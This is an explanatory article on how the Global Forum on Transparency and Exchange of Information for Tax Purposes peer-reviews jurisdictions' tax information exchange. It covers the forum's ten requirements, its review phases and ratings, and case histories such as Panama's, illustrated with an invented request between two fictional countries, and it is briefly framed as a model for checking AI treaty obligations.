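# Global Forum peer reviews of tax information exchange as a model for checking AI treaty obligations

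## Tax information exchange and the forum that reviews it

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes is an international body that checks whether its members can and do supply tax information when another country asks for it. Its 174 members are called jurisdictions rather than countries because they include territories with their own tax law, such as the British Virgin Islands, as well as states. Officials from some members examine another member's laws and its record of supplying information, and the forum grades and publishes the result.

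These reviews are one answer to a problem that many international agreements share. A state promises to regulate banks or companies on its own territory, but other states have no inspectors there and no power to demand documents, so they need another way to tell whether it keeps the promise. An agreement on AI would raise much the same problem, and the forum has been working on the tax version since 2010.

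### One request, followed through

In an invented case, the tax authority of Norland is investigating the owner of a building firm, who declares a modest income but has just bought a second house. Part of the money came from an account held in the name of a company, Larkfield Ltd, at a bank in Sandholm, a small financial centre. Norland's inspectors suspect that the builder owns Larkfield and keeps untaxed profits there. They cannot order the bank to open its files, because they have no powers outside Norland.

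They can ask, though, under an agreement Norland and Sandholm have signed to exchange tax information. Each country has a competent authority, the office that sends and answers requests. Norland's office writes to Sandholm's with the builder's name and the grounds for suspicion, and asks who owns Larkfield and what has passed through the account in the past five years.

The information Norland requests must be "foreseeably relevant", meaning that it must plausibly bear on Norland's enforcement of its own taxes. A demand for the names of all Norlanders with money in Sandholm would fail as a speculative search. Norland may ask about a defined group of taxpayers whom it cannot yet name if it shows why the information matters. The 2012 version of the model tax treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, settled that such group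 requests are allowed, according to the OECD's *Handbook for Second Round Peer Reviews and New Monitoring Processes* (2025).

Sandholm must now obtain the information, and many things can prevent or delay this. The company register may show only that a local law firm holds Larkfield's shares. Norland needs the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, but Sandholm's law may not require anyone to record that name. The bank may know it, but bank secrecy rules may forbid the bank to tell the tax office. Sandholm may levy no income tax, and its officials may have the power to collect information only for Sandholm's own taxes (a domestic tax interest requirement). The account holder may have a right to be notified of the request and to appeal, which leaves time to empty the account. Even if the law is adequate, the competent authority may be one overworked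 official who replies after Norland's deadline for reassessing the builder has passed.

The agreement stays in force throughout. When Norland receives a late answer, or a letter saying the information is unavailable, it cannot tell from the reply whether Sandholm is unwilling to help, never made its companies keep the record, or searched properly and found nothing. Norland also sees only its own requests, and if it has made two in ten years, it has very little evidence. It could learn far more from the experience of thirty of Sandholm's partners, read alongside Sandholm's statutes and case files. Collecting that material is a job for a common body. The forum tests ten requirements, most of which correspond to a point where a request like Norland's can fail.

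There were doubts from the start about the value of signed agreements. In August 2009, weeks before governments agreed to set up the reviews, the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The OECD meeting 1-2 September 2009* (2009) included the claim that information exchange agreements "do not and cannot work". Peer review can address only part of that objection, because reviewers can find out why Sandholm does not answer requests but cannot help a tax authority that does not know whom to ask about.

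### Exchange on request and automatic exchange

Norland's letter is an example of exchange of information on request, in which one authority asks another about a particular taxpayer or defined group, and the other obtains and sends the information. This kind of exchange depends on someone already having a suspicion.

Automatic exchange does not require suspicion of a particular taxpayer. Under a 2014 standard, banks and other financial institutions report non-residents' accounts to their own tax authority, which sends the data in bulk each year to the countries where the account holders live. The first exchanges took place in 2017. By 2024 they covered more than 171 million accounts holding nearly EUR 13 trillion, according to the OECD's announcement of the forum's annual meeting, *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025). A similar framework for crypto-assets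 is due to start from 2027.

In the forum's annual surveys, jurisdictions have so far reported making more use of individual requests since the automatic exchange of bulk data began. The OECD handbook explains that automatic exchange helps tax authorities detect possible evasion, and requests then help them build the case. An annual report from Sandholm might have alerted Norland to an account far too large for the builder's declared income. But it would not have included the bank statements or Larkfield's books, which Norland may well need if its assessment is to survive an appeal.

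Automatic exchange has its own reviews, under a separate committee. The reviews that began in 2010 concern exchange on request.

### The restructuring of 2009

The forum began in 2000, before its reviews did, and grew out of OECD work on the risks that "non-cooperative jurisdictions" posed to tax compliance. According to the Addis Tax Initiative's *OECD Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, its original members were OECD countries and jurisdictions outside the OECD that had promised to open their records and answer requests.

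For several years the Global Forum mainly produced standards. *The Restructured Global Forum* (2009), by the Bahamas Financial Services Board (BFSB), highlights a 2002 model agreement on information exchange and a 2005 paper on accounting records. From 2006 the forum also published a yearly assessment of the legal and administrative frameworks in more than 80 jurisdictions. But its September 2009 meeting was the first since 2005, as the OECD noted at the time.

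The financial crisis changed this. Governments were short of revenue, and the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, had come to see tax havens as a threat to the financial system. At their London summit in April 2009, they declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over" and said they were ready to use sanctions. The OECD still quotes this declaration as the origin of the forum's present task. On the same day, the OECD published a list that sorted jurisdictions by how far they had adopted the standard. Four were listed as having made no commitment to it, and all four made one within five days.

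A government can commit to the standards in under a week, so its commitment is weak evidence of how its tax office will handle a foreign request for information. Finance ministers meeting in Lecce, Italy, that June called for an effective peer-review mechanism to assess compliance and suggested that an expanded Global Forum could provide it, according to an OECD notice from the same month. *Improved Cooperation to Counter Offshore Non Compliance*, in the offshore finance magazine IFC Review, says that the standards and the forum already existed, and that the G20's political backing convinced jurisdictions that they had to implement the standards as well as commit to them.

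The forum met in Los Cabos, Mexico, on 1 and 2 September 2009, with 178 delegates from some 70 jurisdictions and international organisations. The delegates agreed to widen its membership and put all members on an equal footing. They gave the forum a three-year mandate, recorded in the OECD's *Implementing the Tax Transparency Standards*, to set up a comprehensive peer review of progress towards effective information exchange. The reviews were to cover both law and practice, and to include all members. The delegates also looked for ways to conclude agreements faster, including multilateral ones, and promised technical help to smaller jurisdictions and developing countries.

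The OECD brief *The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2012) reports that jurisdictions had signed more than 700 agreements that met the standard by April 2012. It also counts 70 published review reports and 446 recommendations for improvement, which is more than six per report. Jurisdictions were signing agreements faster, but reviewers kept finding gaps in the laws and procedures needed to honour them.

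### Members and organs

The forum had 89 members after it expanded in 2009 and 108 by the spring of 2012. Suriname became the 174th member on 27 July 2026 (OECD, *Suriname joins Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information*, 2026). According to the OECD's *Who we are*, all OECD and G20 countries belong, as do the financial centres, and most members are now developing countries.

Every member agrees to undergo review. The forum also reviews non-members that matter to its work. Otherwise, if Sandholm started answering requests and a neighbouring island did not, clients who want secrecy could move their companies to the island, and Sandholm would lose business by keeping its word. The forum calls its goal a "level playing field", where nobody chooses a jurisdiction for its secrecy.

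Members meet on an "equal footing" in the plenary, their yearly meeting and the only body that can take decisions for the forum. According to the OECD's *Our structure*, each voice counts equally, and decisions require consensus or, in some cases, consensus minus one, which prevents a lone objector from blocking them. Tax authorities of very different sizes attend. The December 2025 plenary in New Delhi brought together over 400 delegates from more than 120 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

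A Steering Group of 20 members prepares and guides the work between plenaries. Gaël Perraud of France chairs both the group and the forum. Members were less equal in the group at first, as G20 countries held ten of the original 15 seats. The OECD's head presented this to the G20 as a merit of the new structure, in a speech reported in BFSB's *Move to Greater Transparency and International Cooperation in Tax Matters* (2009).

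The Peer Review and Monitoring Group, known until the end of 2024 as the Peer Review Group, is the most important committee for the reviews. Its 30 members meet three or four times a year to discuss and approve reports, which then go to the whole forum for adoption. From the outset it has included places targeted by the campaign against tax havens. France chaired the first group, with Jersey among the vice-chairs, and the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Switzerland and The Bahamas all had seats. A Belgian official now chairs the group, and the vice-chairs come from the Cayman Islands, India, Morocco and the United States. A financial centre that helps to judge others has less reason to call the process an imposition by large countries. Whether such a committee judges strictly enough has to be determined from its reports.

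A permanent secretariat, based at the OECD in Paris, supports the members and the review teams. Each team has two assessors from member jurisdictions. The forum publishes its findings, but neither the secretariat nor the OECD can punish anyone. According to BFSB, the OECD acknowledged this in 2009 and left individual countries to decide what to do about a jurisdiction that ignores the standard.

### The rounds of review

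The first reviews started in March 2010 with 18 jurisdictions, listed in BFSB's *Global Forum* (2010). They included Australia, Canada and Germany as well as the Cayman Islands, Monaco and Panama, so nobody could accuse the large economies of waiting to see how the reviews went for others. The first round lasted until 2016. According to the OECD handbook, the forum assessed 125 jurisdictions and published more than 250 reports, since it usually examined a jurisdiction's law first and its practice later. It gave final ratings to 119 jurisdictions, and the other six could not undergo the review of practice.

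A second round began in 2016 under stricter terms, which the plenary had adopted in Barbados in October 2015. The G20 had asked the forum to draw on the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The main addition was that jurisdictions must be able to tell a partner that asks who the beneficial owners of companies, trusts and bank accounts are. Sandholm can no longer meet the standard by naming the law firm. By December 2025 the forum had rated 129 members in this round and had reviewed the law, but not yet the practice, of 22 more, according to the regulatory news site Regfollower.

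The second round has no fixed end, because new members keep joining and each needs a first full review. The forum plans no third round for now for members that have finished the second. In November 2023 it adopted a lighter system of continuous monitoring, which has applied since 2025 and reserves full reassessments for particular cases. The officials who handle requests, known as competent authorities, are still discussing practical questions. The agenda of their 13th conference, held in Kotor, Montenegro, from 27 to 29 October 2026, included the new monitoring and, as Brodie (2026) reported in *International tax transparency*, how to apply the test of foreseeable relevance.

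## The ten requirements in the terms of reference

Reviewers have to apply the same test to Germany and the Cayman Islands. The test comes from the terms of reference, which the forum adopted in 2010 and revised for the reviews that began in 2016. The document divides the standard for exchange on request into ten essential elements under three headings, A, B and C.

The headings follow the steps of a request. For Norland to learn who owns Larkfield, somebody in Sandholm must have the information (A), and Sandholm's tax authority must have the power to obtain it (B). The two countries also need a legal basis for the exchange and offices that can handle requests (C). According to the OECD's 2025 handbook, exchange will not be effective if any one of these is missing. For example, a treaty would not help Norland if nobody had recorded the owner's name, or if Sandholm's officials were not allowed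 to see the record.

| Element | Subject |
|---|---|
| A.1 | Owners of companies, partnerships, trusts and foundations |
| A.2 | Accounting records |
| A.3 | Bank records |
| B.1 | The authority's power to obtain and supply information |
| B.2 | Rights of the people involved, such as notice and appeal |
| C.1 | Content of the exchange agreements |
| C.2 | Range of partners with an agreement |
| C.3 | Confidentiality |
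| C.4 | Professional secrets and other protected information |
| C.5 | Quality and speed of requests and answers |

### Where the standard comes from

Most of these requirements are older than the reviews. They come mainly from two model texts that governments use as templates when they negotiate treaties.

A 1998 OECD report treated the lack of effective information exchange as a key sign of a harmful tax regime. To remedy this, a working group of the Global Forum drafted the 2002 Model Agreement on Exchange of Information on Tax Matters. The group included OECD countries and 11 other jurisdictions, among them Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man, so some of the financial centres under review helped to write the rules. The model is not binding by itself, but the OECD counts more than 1,600 agreements based on it.

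The other text is Article 26 of the OECD Model Tax Convention, the usual template for treaties that stop two countries from taxing the same income twice. More than 3,000 bilateral treaties follow the convention. In 2005 the OECD brought the article into line with the 2002 agreement. It replaced "necessary" with "foreseeably relevant" and added paragraphs that stop countries from refusing requests because of bank secrecy or the lack of a domestic tax interest. The OECD's 2011 handbook records that Brazil and Thailand had withdrawn the last formal reservations to the article by December 2009, three months before the first reviews started.

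Article 26 also allows automatic and spontaneous exchange, but neither is part of the standard for exchange on request. The detailed rules on accounting records come from the forum's 2005 paper on that subject, and the definition of a beneficial owner comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

### Part A: the information must exist

Under the model agreement, a state need not supply information that neither its authorities nor anyone on its territory has. Sandholm could therefore comply fully with its agreement with Norland and still answer every request by saying that nobody in Sandholm has the information. Part A is meant to prevent this by requiring laws that oblige somebody to hold the information.

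Element A.1 requires that the competent authority be able to identify a company's legal owners (the shareholders in whose names the shares are held), anyone above them in a chain of ownership, and the beneficial owners. If a shareholder is a nominee, the authority must also be able to identify the person for whom the nominee holds the shares. The duty falls first on the jurisdiction under whose law the company was formed. The model agreement makes an exception for companies listed on a stock exchange and for public investment funds, whose owners change constantly, unless a state can obtain the information without disproportionate difficulty.

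Bearer shares are an obvious way around such a rule, because they belong to whoever holds the certificates. Jurisdictions may still allow them, but they need a mechanism for identifying the holders, such as having a recognised custodian keep the certificates so that they can't change hands unnoticed. If Sandholm had no such mechanism, the builder could secretly own all of Larkfield by holding its share certificates.

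Trusts are harder. In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who manages them for beneficiaries. A jurisdiction must take "all reasonable measures" to have the names of all three, and of anyone else in ultimate control, if its law governs the trust, if someone administers the trust there or if a trustee is resident there. First-round reviewers noticed a difficulty with the governing-law condition, which is that someone can create a trust under Sandholm's law with no other connection to Sandholm, so perhaps nobody there has heard of it. Reviewers judge everything a jurisdiction does in light of its circumstances, not against a fixed list of reasonable measures, which leaves them more discretion here than under most of the other elements.

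A partial failure to meet A.1 is usually enough for a request to fail. The OECD handbook gives the example of a law that does not require ownership records for one type of company. Such a gap matters, even if it looks small, because people who want to hide can choose the type of entity they use. If Sandholm had identified the owners of ordinary companies but not the partners in limited partnerships, the builder's adviser would presumably have recommended a limited partnership.

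Element A.2 requires reliable accounts. They must explain all transactions, allow someone to work out the entity's financial position at any time with reasonable accuracy, and include the underlying documents, such as invoices and contracts. Suppose the building firm has been paying Larkfield for "consultancy". The bank statement shows the payment, but Norland needs the contract and the invoice to find out whether Larkfield did any work for the money. A company that does all its business abroad and owes Sandholm no tax may have little reason to keep such papers unless the law requires it.

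Under A.3, banks must keep all records of their customers' accounts and transactions, and know the legal and beneficial owners of those accounts. This gives Norland another chance to find the builder's name if the company register lists only the law firm's.

All these records must be kept for at least five years after the end of the period they relate to, even if the company no longer exists. Without this rule, the builder could dissolve Larkfield as soon as he heard of the investigation, and its books could lawfully be destroyed. The five-year minimum also gives Norland a reason to send its request soon. Its inspectors want the transactions of the past five years, and if they wait another year, the bank may already have destroyed the earliest statements.

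Finally, the jurisdiction must monitor whether companies, trustees and banks keep the required records, and must have strong enough powers to make them comply. If Sandholm's law requires a record but the law firm never made it, Norland is no better off than if the law had not required it. The handbook advises reviewers to be cautious about accepting a government's claim that it inspects every record keeper once every three years if it cannot produce any figures on inspections.

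### Part B: the authority must be able to get it

Element B.1 requires the competent authority to have the power to obtain the information from anyone on its territory who possesses or controls it, including banks, nominees and trustees. Control is broader than possession. If the law firm stores Larkfield's papers in a warehouse abroad but has the right to send for them, it controls them, and Sandholm's officials must be able to demand them. The officials must also be able to compel anyone who refuses. They must use these powers even if Sandholm does not need the information for its own taxes, so a law with a domestic tax interest requirement does not meet B.1.

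A state cannot refuse a request on grounds of bank secrecy either. The model agreement lets a state decline if disclosure would be contrary to its public policy, but it also expressly requires access to bank information, so, according to the official commentary, secrecy cannot count as public policy. A state may still require its tax office to go through a court, as long as the procedure is not so slow and burdensome that it impedes access. The handbook treats an inability to get bank information as a fundamental failure. In the builder's case, that failure would probably end the enquiry, because the bank would have his name but Sandholm's officials could not ask for it.

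Element B.2 covers the rights of people whose information is to be sent abroad. Some legal systems require the authority to notify them first and allow them to appeal. The commentary on Article 26 gives good reasons for this. Notice can reveal that officials have confused two people with the same name, and it may lead a taxpayer to cooperate. The standard therefore allows these rights as long as they do not "unduly prevent or delay" the exchange. A genuine safeguard may slow down an answer, but according to the commentary on the model agreement, the delay becomes undue when it calls into question whether the agreement is of any use to the requesting country.

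Notification rules must, however, allow exceptions. Sandholm should be able to skip the notice if the request is very urgent, or if a warning is likely to undermine Norland's investigation. If Sandholm's law requires notice within a fixed time after the exchange, Norland must also be able to ask for an exception on reasonable grounds. Reviewers in the first round marked down laws without such exceptions, even when they found no problems in practice. One reason to be strict is that a partner with a sensitive case might well not send a request to a jurisdiction that is bound to warn the suspect.

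One conflict remains open because the commentary on the model agreement accepts that procedural rights may arise from human rights treaties and may take precedence over the agreement. A court in Sandholm could then uphold the builder's right to a hearing, and Norland would have to wait.

### Part C: what the agreements must contain

Officials generally cannot send a taxpayer's file abroad without a legal basis, usually a treaty. Element C.1 requires the treaty to cover civil as well as criminal tax matters. The treaty may not make exchange depend on dual criminality, the condition that the conduct would be a crime in both countries. Sandholm levies no income tax, so hiding income from the tax office can hardly be a crime there, and Norland's tax cases would repeatedly fail under such a condition. The treaty must also cover information about anyone, whether or not they are a resident or national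 of either country.

Norland's courts may not accept a plain photocopy as evidence, so the agreement should let Norland ask for authenticated copies or witness statements, as far as Sandholm's law permits. The agreement must also be in force, with any legislation it needs. Norland's inspectors cannot use a signed agreement until both countries have completed the formalities.

Parts B and C overlap on purpose. A treaty may forbid Sandholm from refusing a request because of bank secrecy, while Sandholm's banking act still gives officials no power to override that secrecy. The reviewers then make the same recommendation under both B.1 and C.1, because Sandholm has promised something that its own law prevents it from doing.

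### Foreseeable relevance and group requests

To meet C.1, an agreement must provide for the exchange of all foreseeably relevant information. The test has to prevent Norland from using the agreement for speculative searches of Sandholm's banks, while also preventing Sandholm from dismissing every inconvenient request as speculative.

The commentary on Article 26 requires a "reasonable possibility", at the time of the request, that the information will be relevant. The request is still valid even if Larkfield's bank statements later show no wrongdoing. Norland cannot know what they contain until it has read them, so Sandholm may not refuse merely because their value is uncertain. If the request is unclear, the two offices should consult. But once Norland has explained the connection with its investigation, Sandholm may not withhold information that it thinks irrelevant. It can ask for clarification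 if it learns of facts that cast doubt on part of the request. The rule thus leaves the judgement mostly to the requesting country, which knows the case but also has an interest in asking for too much.

Norland has to give reasons in return, and the model agreement has a checklist of seven items. Norland must identify the builder, describe the information and the form in which it wants it, and state the tax purpose. It must give its grounds for believing that the information is in Sandholm, and name the bank or other holder if it can. It must declare that the request conforms to its own law and that it could obtain such information under that law if the information were in Norland. It must also declare that it has tried all the means available on its own territory, except disproportionately difficult ones.

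A request need not name the taxpayer if other details identify them. In one of the commentary's examples, a tax authority studies a year of transactions with foreign credit cards and picks out the cards whose pattern of use suggests that the holders live in its country. It may then send the card numbers to the country of the issuing bank and ask who the holders are.

Two more examples resemble the builder's case. In the first, investigators have signs that a Mr X holds undeclared accounts at a particular foreign bank, and they know from experience that people put such accounts in relatives' names. They may ask about every account he beneficially owns there and about accounts in the names of his spouse and two children. In the second, a former employee tells the tax office that three managers secretly own the foreign company that owns their employer. The managers deny it. The tax office may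 ask the foreign authority whether they own the company directly or through shell companies and nominees. If the authority cannot tell, the tax office may ask for the shareholders' names and use them to continue its inquiry.

Norland would have more to prove if it suspected a group of people it could not identify individually. It would have to describe the group in detail, set out the facts that led to the request, and explain the applicable law. It would also need a clear factual basis for believing that members of the group had broken that law, and would have to show that the information would help establish whether they had complied.

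The commentary illustrates this with a financial firm that sells an investment product abroad and misleadingly suggests that the income is tax-free. The customers' home country publishes a warning, but the firm keeps selling. The tax authority finds several residents who bought the product, none of whom declared the income, and has no other way at home to find the rest. It may ask the firm's country for the names of all its residents who have an account with the firm and invested in the product. In another example, a tax authority asks for the names and balances of all its residents with accounts at a certain bank, and mentions only that the bank is known to have many foreign customers. The other country need not answer.

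Each of these authorities wants a list of one firm's customers, but only the valid request includes evidence that those customers have been breaking the law. The requirement protects people who merely bank abroad, but it probably also protects the customers of a discreet bank. If a firm advertises a tax dodge on its website, a tax authority can use the advertisement as evidence against the firm's clients, but an authority that has not yet caught anyone at a quieter institution will struggle to find the facts it needs for a group request.

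### Partners, confidentiality and time limits

Element C.2 requires a jurisdiction to have agreements with all relevant partners, meaning all those that want one. Before the reviews began, the usual measure was the number of agreements signed. In April 2009 the OECD considered a jurisdiction to have substantially implemented the standard once it had signed 12, whoever the partners were. A financial centre could reach that number by signing with places whose residents kept little money in its banks. The 2010 terms of reference, reprinted in the OECD's 2011 handbook, stated that 12 would be too few for some jurisdictions and ruled out a network made up only of partners without economic significance.

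Under the present terms, if Norland asks for an agreement, Sandholm is expected to conclude one that meets the standard without insisting on extra conditions. Without a legal basis for exchange, Norland could not make a valid request for tax information. If both countries join the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, a multilateral treaty of the OECD and the Council of Europe, it provides that basis and they need no separate agreement. The standard does not require any country to join the Convention.

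C.3 requires confidentiality for the request as well as the answer. Norland's letter contains the builder's name and the grounds for suspecting him, and a leak in Sandholm would give him time to move the money. Sandholm's officials may tell the bank only what it needs to find the account, and should not hand over the letter. Norland may show the bank statements only to the people and courts concerned with assessing, collecting and enforcing its taxes, and to those who oversee them. It may produce them in open court. It needs Sandholm's consent to use them for another purpose, such as a corruption case, and the law of both countries must permit that use. Few authorities would send bank records to an office that leaks, and if Norland breaks these rules, Sandholm may suspend its help until it receives proper assurances.

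Element C.4 lets Sandholm withhold trade or professional secrets, confidential communications between lawyer and client, and information whose disclosure would be contrary to public policy. The danger for Norland is that Sandholm reads these exceptions too widely. For example, the law firm that holds Larkfield's shares might claim that everything in its files is privileged. But the model agreement limits the privilege to communications for the purpose of legal advice or legal proceedings, so it does not cover a record of whose shares the firm holds merely because a lawyer keeps it.

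Under C.5, Sandholm must be able to respond within 90 days, but an update on the status of the request counts as a response. The rule comes from the model agreement, which also requires Sandholm to confirm receipt in writing and to point out any defects in the request within 60 days. If it cannot supply the information within 90 days, it must explain the obstacle or its reasons for refusing. With an update, Norland can at least decide whether to wait or try something else, but its own deadline for reassessing the builder keeps running. Countries may also adopt the stricter limits in the commentary on Article 26, which require the information itself within two months if the tax authority already has it and within six months otherwise.

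The same element requires a jurisdiction to have enough staff and sensible procedures, and forbids it from placing unreasonable conditions on help. It also applies to the requests a jurisdiction sends, since Sandholm cannot do much with a letter that omits the tax purpose or misidentifies the taxpayer. No jurisdiction has to send requests, and Sandholm may never need to because it has no income tax.

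### What the 2016 revision added

The main addition in 2016 was the duty to identify beneficial owners, whom the 2010 terms could miss. Those terms already required jurisdictions to know for whom a nominee held shares and who was in the chain of ownership. But someone can control a company without owning any of it, for instance through a power to appoint its directors, and might not appear in the records at all. The 2010 terms also did not expressly require information on the beneficial owners of bank accounts.

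The FATF was already recommending that governments make the real ownership and control of companies transparent. The G20 asked the forum to draw on this work at the St Petersburg summit in September 2013. The OECD's *Exchange of Information on Request* (2016) explains the change as a response to that call and as a way to ensure a level playing field. The change also has a practical purpose, since Norland cannot assess the income of someone whose name it does not have.

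The forum adopted the FATF's definition but cautioned that rules against money laundering serve a different purpose, and that reviewers should not demand more than the exchange of tax information requires. It made several smaller changes at the same time.

| Subject | 2010 terms | 2016 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year record keeping | Accounting records | Ownership, accounting and bank records, even after an entity has closed |
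| Enforcement of record duties | Express requirement for ownership records | Requirement for all of Part A, including monitoring |
| Notification of taxpayers | Exceptions to notice before the exchange | Exceptions to notice after the exchange as well |
| Group requests | No express rule | Valid if the requesting country sufficiently shows their foreseeable relevance |
| Element C.5 | Timely answers | Timely answers of good quality, and requests of good quality |

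The revision also extended the rules on foreign companies, but less than those on local ones. Suppose Larkfield was formed in another country but has its headquarters in Sandholm. Sandholm must have information on its legal owners, but on its beneficial owners only to the extent that Larkfield deals with a bank, law firm or other service provider that has duties under anti-money-laundering law. Larkfield has an account at a Sandholm bank, so the builder's name should be on file there. If he had run the company from Sandholm without such a provider, Norland might have had to send a new request to the country where Larkfield was formed.

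## Reviewing the law and then the practice

Reviewers can find a gap in Sandholm's law on company records by reading its statutes. To learn whether anyone makes the law firm keep those records, they have to look at inspection figures, procedures and the experience of other tax authorities.

The forum therefore divides its reviews into Phase 1, which covers a jurisdiction's legal and regulatory framework, and Phase 2, which covers how that framework works in practice. In the first round, the two phases were usually one to three years apart. Jurisdictions with the weakest laws had to change them before the forum would examine their practice.

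### Phase 1 and its three determinations

In Phase 1, assessors compare laws, regulations and exchange agreements with the terms of reference. They make a finding, called a determination, on every element except C.5. The tests come from the OECD's *Note on assessment criteria for Round 2 peer reviews and non-member reviews* (2021). The Sandholm examples are invented.

| Determination | Test | Example |
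|---|---|---|
| In Place | No material deficiency | The rules on ownership records omit an old kind of partnership, of which three remain |
| Needs Improvement | A deficiency in a material aspect of the element | The rules omit all limited partnerships |
| Not in Place | A fundamental deficiency that may widely prevent exchange | Officials cannot obtain bank records for a foreign request |

A deficiency is material if it prevents the jurisdiction from implementing a core aspect of the element. A smaller gap may lead to a recommendation, but the element stays In Place. Assessors also have to consider how widely a gap applies. The same omission counts for less if it affects three partnerships than if it affects three thousand, so two teams could reasonably disagree about a case in between.

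The name of the middle determination sounds a little better than the finding it describes. Its full wording begins "in place, but", and the forum's tables often show only that part. A government can truthfully announce that an element is in place even when reviewers have found a material gap in it.

C.5 gets no determination because it concerns the speed and quality of requests and answers, which reviewers can't judge from a statute. Sandholm could write a 90-day limit into its law and miss it every time, or answer within a week without any limit.

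### What Phase 2 adds

In Phase 2, assessors find out whether the rules work when a request arrives. According to the OECD handbook, they look at how the authority uses its powers to compel people to hand over information, how long it takes to answer different kinds of request, and what causes delays. They also examine the authority's staffing, its manuals and databases, and how it protects confidential material.

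Viet Nam's 2025 review, which covered law and practice together, illustrates the difference between them. Reviewers found substantial delays in answering partners and weak procedures for keeping partners' information confidential (RegFollower, 2025). Reading Vietnamese tax law would not have revealed the delays. The reviewers also found that officials could not legally make full use of their broad domestic powers for foreign requests.

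Phase 2 also covers whether the authorities enforce the duty to keep records, even if hardly any requests arrive. The OECD note says that the rules must be sufficient to work properly if requests eventually come. An authority cannot create old records when it needs them. If Norland sends its first request in 2030 about payments made in 2026, Sandholm's ability to answer depends on whether somebody was making its companies keep accounts in 2026. A successful request proves only that one company kept its records, so inspection figures and penalties are better evidence about the others.

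In its 2026 review of Gabon, the forum could not establish whether the record-keeping rules worked because it lacked detailed information on supervision and enforcement. It lowered Gabon's ratings for accounting and banking information from Compliant in 2016 to Partially Compliant (OECD 2026), and did not have to show that a particular record was missing.

A separate Phase 2 review does not normally reopen the findings of Phase 1. In the first round, assessors returned to a legal finding only if the law had changed, the earlier analysis contained a clear error or omission, or practice had revealed a significant gap. The forum adopted this approach partly for consistency, since jurisdictions that had both phases assessed together had their law examined only once. Phased reviews still follow it today. The approach saves work, but it gives considerable weight to a legal analysis that the first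 team made without seeing how the law operates.

### The gate between the phases

The forum does not let a jurisdiction move to Phase 2 if it lacks elements crucial to effective exchange in its case. If Sandholm's officials cannot obtain bank records, for example, a review of their practice would mostly confirm that they do not send any to other jurisdictions.

There is no fixed formula, but in the first round a jurisdiction generally could not proceed to Phase 2 if two or more of these elements were Not in Place: ownership (A.1), accounts (A.2), access powers (B.1), the content of agreements (C.1) and the range of partners (C.2). By October 2014, 105 jurisdictions had completed Phase 1, and the OECD (2014) listed 12 that could not move on: Brunei Darussalam, Dominica, Guatemala, Lebanon, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Panama, Switzerland, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vanuatu.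 Switzerland's Phase 2 review was subject to conditions even though it had held a seat on the first Peer Review Group.

A year later, five of the 12 had moved ahead and Kazakhstan had joined the remaining seven. The OECD's *Phase 1 and Phase 2 Reviews* (2015), a table of results as of October 2015, gives the determinations for these eight.

| Jurisdiction | Which of the five elements were Not in Place |
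|---|---|
| Guatemala | B.1, C.1, C.2 |
| Kazakhstan | B.1, C.1 |
| Lebanon | A.1, B.1, C.1, C.2 |
| Liberia | A.1, A.2 |
| Micronesia | A.2, B.1, C.1, C.2 |
| Nauru | A.1, A.2, B.1, C.1, C.2 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | B.1, C.1, C.2 |
| Vanuatu | A.2, B.1, C.1, C.2 |

Seven of the eight failed both B.1 and C.1. These two elements overlap, since a lack of access powers counts under both. One serious gap in a tax authority's powers could therefore meet the "two or more" threshold and stop a jurisdiction from proceeding, while a serious gap in the rules on ownership records could not do so by itself. Nine jurisdictions in the same table had just one element Not in Place, always A.1 or A.2, and the forum let all nine proceed.

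At first, a jurisdiction blocked from Phase 2 received no rating, so it escaped a bad one, while jurisdictions with better laws went on to Phase 2 and risked a low grade. The forum closed this loophole with a special procedure. Jurisdictions that had not acted on their Phase 1 recommendations for more than two years would receive an overall rating of Non-Compliant, the lowest of four grades, unless a supplementary review showed sufficient progress, according to the OECD's *Tax Transparency 2015* (2015). By October 2015, Guatemala and Trinidad and Tobago had that rating without a Phase 2 review or ratings for the individual elements. The forum has since assessed all the jurisdictions it blocked in the first round.

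The present rule is similar. A jurisdiction blocked from Phase 2 must make substantial progress within two years of the adoption of its Phase 1 report, or it is rated Non-Compliant overall, regardless of its experience in exchanging information. Jordan is now blocked until it improves its domestic and international legal framework. Its Phase 1 report, which the RegFollower article dates to November 2025, found that its law gives no access to banking information in most cases.

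### Panama, 2010 to 2015

Panama went through Phase 1 in the year the reviews began. Two assessors, one from the British tax authority and one from the South African, worked with a member of the secretariat to examine the law as it stood in May 2010. Panama had committed to the standard in 2002 but had taken no part in international tax cooperation until March 2010, when it signed its first double taxation treaty, with Mexico.

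The OECD report on Panama described significant problems in five areas. Information on the owners of companies was not reliably available, particularly for joint stock corporations. Accounting information was a problem for entities with no income from Panamanian sources. Panama generally taxes only income from its own territory, so its tax office had the least interest in these entities, even though a foreign tax office might have a great deal. The assessors were also unsure how far officials' powers to obtain information went, and they criticised the sanctions that applied when information was not kept or produced.

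The fifth problem was Panama's reluctance to sign agreements that dealt only with information exchange. It preferred full double taxation treaties, and it had amended its law so that officials could obtain and send information under those treaties but not under the simpler agreements. A country that wanted only information from Panama would have had to negotiate a much larger treaty to get it.

The report recommended that Panama not move to Phase 2 until it had acted on the recommendations, and called for a detailed written account of its progress within 12 months. Panama then spent several years changing its law. In 2013 it approved a custody system for bearer shares, but the law was not due to take effect until 2015.

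The delay seems to have hurt Panama. In March 2014, while the forum's reviewers were meeting in Malta, Panama's finance minister, Frank De Lima, said he expected a negative result. Newsroom Panama's *Panama set for failure in OECD transparency review* identified the unimplemented rules on bearer shares as the main obstacle. De Lima said that one option was to bring the law into force earlier. The forum's current methodology counts only legislation in force by a cut-off date, so a law that had passed but not yet taken effect by then would not help a jurisdiction today either.

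The minister was right. The OECD published Panama's supplementary Phase 1 report on 24 April 2014, but Panama still did not move to Phase 2. Botswana, Niue and the United Arab Emirates also completed supplementary Phase 1 reports that year, and all three moved to Phase 2.

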